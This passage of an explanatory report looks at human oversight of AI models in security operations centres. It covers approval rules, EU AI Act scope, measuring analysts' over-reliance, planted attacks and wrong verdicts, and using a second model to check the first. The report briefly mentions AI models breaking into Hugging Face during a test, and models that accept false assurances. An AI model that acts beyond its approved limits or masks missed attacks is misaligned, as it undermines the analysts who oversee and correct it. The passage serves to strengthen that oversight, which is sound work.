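| Notifying a regulator | Suggests, by drafting the notice | The firm is responsible for the statement and cannot take it back unseen |

During office hours, a model could be allowed to lock ordinary accounts unless an analyst stops it, since an analyst who knows that the account's owner is travelling has time to object. Administrators' accounts need more care because locking one during an attack could shut out the person repairing the damage.

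Approval is too slow for some server attacks. If ransomware is spreading at night, isolating a server might prevent 2,000 hours of damage instead of 200. If a mistaken isolation still loses 50 hours, the probability of an attack needed to justify isolation falls from 20% to about 2.4%. The firm could decide in advance that a model may isolate certain servers without approval when it detects files being encrypted quickly, and keep the approval rule for everything else.

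Speed is a much weaker reason to let a model take the last two decisions alone. A design risk can usually wait for a meeting. Even the four-hour deadline that the EU sets for banks leaves time for a person to read a notice before sending it.

### What do governments advise?

Official advice in the United States supports some automatic containment. The incident response guide by Nelson and colleagues, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology finalised in April 2025, advises organisations to consider letting security tools automatically quarantine malicious software or move an infected computer to an isolated network. It also recommends that staff be able to choose and carry out such actions themselves, instead of the automatic measures or alongside them. It recommends that designated people contact regulators, following the criteria in the response plan and with management's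 approval. A model could draft the notice to a regulator but should not send it.

Guidance on agents is more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from six government agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. It covers agents in general, and its main recommendations on human control are:

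- People who design or operate the system decide which actions need approval, and the agent does not.
- An agent never takes a high-impact action without prior approval.
- Organisations classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether they can reverse it.
- A person reviews any request to delete logs.
- An agent that is uncertain stops and asks a person.

The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of a SOC's work, such as investigating the clerk's case, which requires reading private email. A later statement from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) is less restrictive. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, the agency wrote that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses,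 keep human approval for high-impact actions, and give agents more freedom only as confidence in them grows.

Neither document is binding, and both fit the table fairly well. Their main difficulty is that they rely on human approval, which approval fatigue can weaken. A team that asks an analyst to approve everything could follow the advice and still have little real oversight.

### Does the EU AI Act require a person?

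Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this oversight includes being able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. They point out that such rules give little indication of whether people can realistically do all this for every decision.

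Most SOC tools probably fall outside Article 14. The high-risk list in Annex III of the Act includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies, but the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, applies this exclusion to a tool that monitors an energy grid's networks for cyber threats. The tool only alerts security staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid, and the Commission does not class it as high-risk. An agent that could disconnect the grid's control equipment would differ in both respects, so the same answer may not apply.

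The Commission also published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* confirms that the draft excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity from the critical infrastructure category. The position is less clear for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts, where the draft names cybersecurity systems as potentially high-risk (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). A security tool that also scores employees' behaviour might fall under the separate heading of workforce management and would need separate legal advice.

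Even the tools that Article 14 covers do not have to comply with it yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In general, a system already in service by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers of security tools often replace the underlying model, and it may be hard to tell when a replacement counts as a significant change.

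## How can a team test its reliance and correct it?

A team can test its reliance by comparing analysts' judgements before and after they see the model's verdict, re-examining some closed alerts, and planting attacks to see whether anyone catches them. Correcting reliance is harder. Having analysts decide before they see the verdict has fairly good experimental support, but it takes time and doesn't always work. Showing them explanations or confidence figures has less support.

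### Two rates instead of one

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the analyst's final answer matches the model's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that this rate doesn't show whether people were right to agree. An analyst who agrees with the model's correct verdict may have learned something from it or may already have thought the same.

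*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two rates that avoid this problem. Each person records a judgement, sees the AI's advice, and records a final judgement.

- **Switching to right advice:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person ends up right.
- **Resisting wrong advice:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stays right.

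Cases where both gave the same answer at first are left out, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person followed.

Suppose two analysts judge the same 100 past alerts as malicious or harmless. They happen to start with the same answers, and the model is right about 80 of the alerts.

| Analyst at first | Model | Cases | Analyst A ends up agreeing with the model | Analyst B ends up agreeing with the model |
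|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **86** | **86** |

Both analysts have an agreement rate of 86%, but analyst A switched to right advice in 70% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 80%, while analyst B's rates were only 40% and 20%. A finished with 82 right answers, up from 70 and slightly better than the model alone. B finished with 70, the same as without the model's help.

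Agreement was similarly misleading in a trial of an AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In 120 readings the AI's prediction was wrong, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. Those 93 matches overstate over-reliance, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The other 12 were right diagnoses that became wrong. Pathologists had been right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so at least three in ten of their right diagnoses became wrong with it.

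A team needs many cases to estimate the two rates precisely. Analyst A resisted wrong advice in 8 of 10 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. The team can collect evidence faster by adding cases with wrong verdicts. It should also count wrong "harmless" verdicts separately from wrong "malicious" ones, because over-reliance in the phishing trial was clear only for the "harmless" ones.

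Asking analysts for their own judgement before they see the model's verdict probably makes them more careful, so they may do better in this test than on an ordinary shift, when the verdict arrives with the alert. A team therefore also needs tests that don't change the normal routine.

### Re-examining closed alerts

One such test is to have someone reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts. If a share *p* of all closures are missed attacks, the probability of finding none in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So if the team finds no missed attacks in 3,000 checks, it can be 95% confident that they make up less than about 0.1% of closures.

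At 1,000 closures a day, an error rate of 0.1% still allows one missed attack a day. If only 0.01% of alerts come from attacks, as in one large SOC, even a model that wrongly closed every attack would have about a 74% chance of passing this test. The 3,000 checks would also take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

The person checking can miss attacks too. In the phishing trial, analysts without AI missed 17% of the wrongly cleared attacks, and at that rate the limit rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. A checker who knows that the sample contains only alerts closed as harmless also knows the verdict on each one, so mixing in some escalated alerts helps to hide it.

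A few random checks are still worth doing, because they can reveal a kind of miss that nobody thought to look for. A team can aim other checks at closed alerts where a miss would do the most harm, such as those about administrators or people who approve payments. It should keep the two sets of results separate, because the calculation applies only to the random sample.

### Planting attacks

Planted attacks give more information per test because every test case is an attack. If the team plants 60 attacks and catches them all, it can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of such attacks. The 5% is a share of attacks, whereas the earlier 0.1% was a share of closures.

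The difference is large in practice. With 1,000 alerts a day and a base rate of 0.01%, about 37 real attacks arrive each year, and missing 5% of them would mean missing about two. The 3,000 random checks could rule out only a total above about 365 missed attacks a year.

The 5% applies only to attacks like the planted ones. Canale's simulated system missed most of the newer types of attack, so a team that plants only familiar types may get a result that is too favourable. A red teamer who doesn't work on the detection rules could design the planted attacks and change them often.

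A team can also test its analysts by planting wrong verdicts in the model's output. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so senior analysts need testing too.

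The attacks in these tests should be simulated or taken from old cases, because planting a "harmless" verdict on a live attack could cause damage. A supervisor on each shift should have a list of the tests, so that nobody locks a real account or notifies a customer because of an exercise. Analysts should know that tests happen, but not when.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. In some versions of the task, people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. In others they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

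These obstacles cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people who faced obstacles found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the obstacles removed only part of the harm. Over all the questions, people using the AI were about as accurate with obstacles (57%) as without them (56%), and both groups were more accurate than people without AI (42%).

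Other studies suggest that the order matters less in some kinds of work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three similar measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports a small comparison in which specialists who saw the advice alongside the case did about as well as those who decided first, and sometimes better.

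In a SOC, the main drawback of having analysts investigate an alert before seeing the model's verdict is the time it takes, since they do the work the model was supposed to save. This approach therefore suits high-impact decisions, such as whether to isolate a server, and samples of routine ones.

### Hiding the verdict but showing the evidence

An easier option is to let the model collect the evidence but hide its conclusion until the analyst has recorded one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested something similar on about 400 people, who answered logic questions from an American law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in photographs. They answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. The table gives the results for the logic questions, using measures closely related to Schemmer and colleagues' two rates.

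| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 66% | 44% |
| The same, with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| The same, with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Argument only, without the answer | 58% | 63% |

Removing the answer made people better at resisting wrong advice, but they may also have used right advice less. The drop in use of right advice was clear on the photographs but could be chance on the logic questions. On the photographs, resistance to wrong advice rose from 15% to 43% and use of right advice fell from 91% to 67%, if any move towards the advice counts as relying on it.

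Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two rates on the logic questions, and none of the changes did so on the photographs. Each person answered only four questions, though, and analysts who see the same reminder on every alert will probably stop reading it.

Hiding the model's verdict should add little time to a SOC's work. Banstola and colleagues observed that analysts spend a small fraction of their time on a ticket judging it, and most of the rest copying values between systems and waiting for results. The model can still handle those tasks while its verdict is hidden, but hiding the verdict won't reveal evidence that the model never looked for.

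### Explanations

Explanations seem to help people accept right advice more than reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the rate of switching to right advice from 30% to 39%, a borderline significant increase, but barely changed the rate of resisting wrong advice (72% and 69%). In another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

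Some explanations make over-reliance worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people given explanations with examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people given lists of influential features, but less likely to resist wrong advice than people given no explanation. A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found no significant difference in performance between people whose AI gave explanations and people whose AI did not.

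*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking was easier than doing the task alone. A team should therefore ask the model for reasons that an analyst can check in a minute, such as "the clerk has approved leave until Tuesday, and this laptop is on the firm's equipment list". If the model can't give such a reason, the alert should probably stay open.

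### Confidence figures and source links

Showing analysts a confidence figure may not help them judge when to rely on a model. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect on appropriate reliance. In Rajhans's small study of simulated alerts, participants judged 65% of alerts correctly with a confidence display alone, the worst result of the four designs. They judged 78% correctly when they could see what would have changed the verdict, such as the address not being on a list of known threats.

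Withholding a model's uncertain predictions can reduce over-reliance, but it can also lead people to miss more problems. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Where the AI was inaccurate, they were right 63% of the time without it, 53% with it, and 62% when it withheld its uncertain predictions. But they also missed more diagnoses when predictions were withheld. Analysts might similarly take a missing verdict to mean that nothing is wrong, so a SOC should mark such alerts "unresolved" and assign them to someone. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how such signals affect whether analysts escalate alerts.

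Links to the original records at least let an analyst check a statement, though they don't help one who is too busy to open them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. Sceptical people may be keener to look at evidence, so this finding doesn't show that evidence makes people careful.

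### A second reviewer and rotation

Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the remedies that had a positive effect. In a SOC, the value of a second opinion depends heavily on what the second analyst sees. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict in the phishing trial missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared. If two such analysts erred independently, both would miss about 21% of those attacks. If the second analyst didn't see the verdict and missed 17%, both would miss only about 8%. The true figures would be higher, because a convincing email tends to fool both people. A second reviewer who sees both the model's verdict and a colleague's approval has even more reason to agree.

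Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating duties, but Raees and Papangelis's review does not include rotation among its remedies. Rotation could waste useful experience, since someone who has supervised an agent for months may know how it usually behaves. A team that tries rotation should compare the results of its planted tests before and after.

Few of these experiments tested people doing their own jobs. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. A SOC should therefore treat each remedy as a promising idea to test on its own staff.

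### Can a second model check the first?

A second model costs less than a second analyst, but it may have the same bias. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao tested how 11 model configurations treat the output of a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. The models had to judge whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Some received true notes from the analyser, and others received one of two kinds of false note:

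- A **false assurance** claimed that a missing safety check was present.
- A **false alarm** claimed that a check was missing when it was there.

False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Models seem to respond to an alarm by looking for the missing check, and to an assurance by moving on. Analysts in the phishing trial showed much the same bias.

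The model could often have found the error. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat, in a separate request, to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. They then gave the model these results before it judged the code. On 300 new pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, its accuracy when given false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy when the claims were true did not fall. A second model, qwen-plus, gained only 6 points, which could be chance.

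Instructions were less reliable. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on fresh code, a gain that was not significant. A team that picks the best of several prompts using one set of alerts could be misled in the same way, so it should test that prompt on alerts it hasn't used.

The study concerned code, and nobody seems to have repeated it with SOC alerts, but it suggests that a second model should not simply be given the first model's report and asked to review it. A better procedure would split the report into separate claims, such as "No forwarding rule exists", have the second model check each one against the original logs, and show the analyst any that the logs contradict. This can catch false assurances, but if the report never mentions forwarding rules, the second model has no claim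 about them to check.

### An illustrative week for a ten-person SOC

The schedule below is an untested illustration. It assumes ten people each working 40 hours a week, a model that closes about 1,000 alerts a day, and ten minutes for each alert a person examines.

| Area | Weekly task | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Re-examine 30 closed alerts drawn at random, with the verdict hidden | 5 |
| Triage | Re-examine 24 closed alerts about administrators, payments and new systems | 4 |
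| Triage | Plant five simulated attacks and discuss the results | 3 |
| Triage | Judge 30 past cases before and after seeing the model's verdict, including some planted wrong ones | 5 |
| Triage | Have a senior analyst settle disagreements | 2 |
| Threat modelling | For one new system, list threats before opening the tool, then compare the lists | 4 |
| Reports | For one serious incident, write the conclusion and open questions before reading the model's draft, then trace its statements to the records | 3 |
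| All | Record the results and decide what to change | 1 |
| **Total** | | **27** |

This takes about 7% of the team's 400 hours. The 30 past cases each week also give junior analysts practice without the model. They add up to more than 100 in a month, enough for a first rough estimate of the two rates. The planted attacks reach 60 in 12 weeks. The random checks reach only 1,560 in a year, so they are mainly useful for finding surprises.

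Threat modelling and reports need their own tests. Once a quarter, the team could run the threat-modelling tool on an old design whose flaws are now known and count how many of them it lists. Once a month, the team could insert a false statement into the report on a closed case, remove any mention of a failed search, and see whether the editor notices either change.

The results should lead to specific changes:

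- If the model closes a planted attack, the team stops automatic closing for that kind of alert and reopens recent ones like it.
- If analysts often accept wrong "harmless" verdicts, the team hides the verdict on those alerts until they have recorded their own.
- If analysts often reject right verdicts, the team finds out why. The model may lack local information, or its evidence may be too hard to check. If neither is true, analysts can spend less time rechecking that kind of alert.
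- If the supplier changes the model, the team repeats the planted tests before letting the new version close alerts alone.

A smaller team could start with the planted attacks and the 30 past cases, which together take eight hours a week and test both the model and the people.
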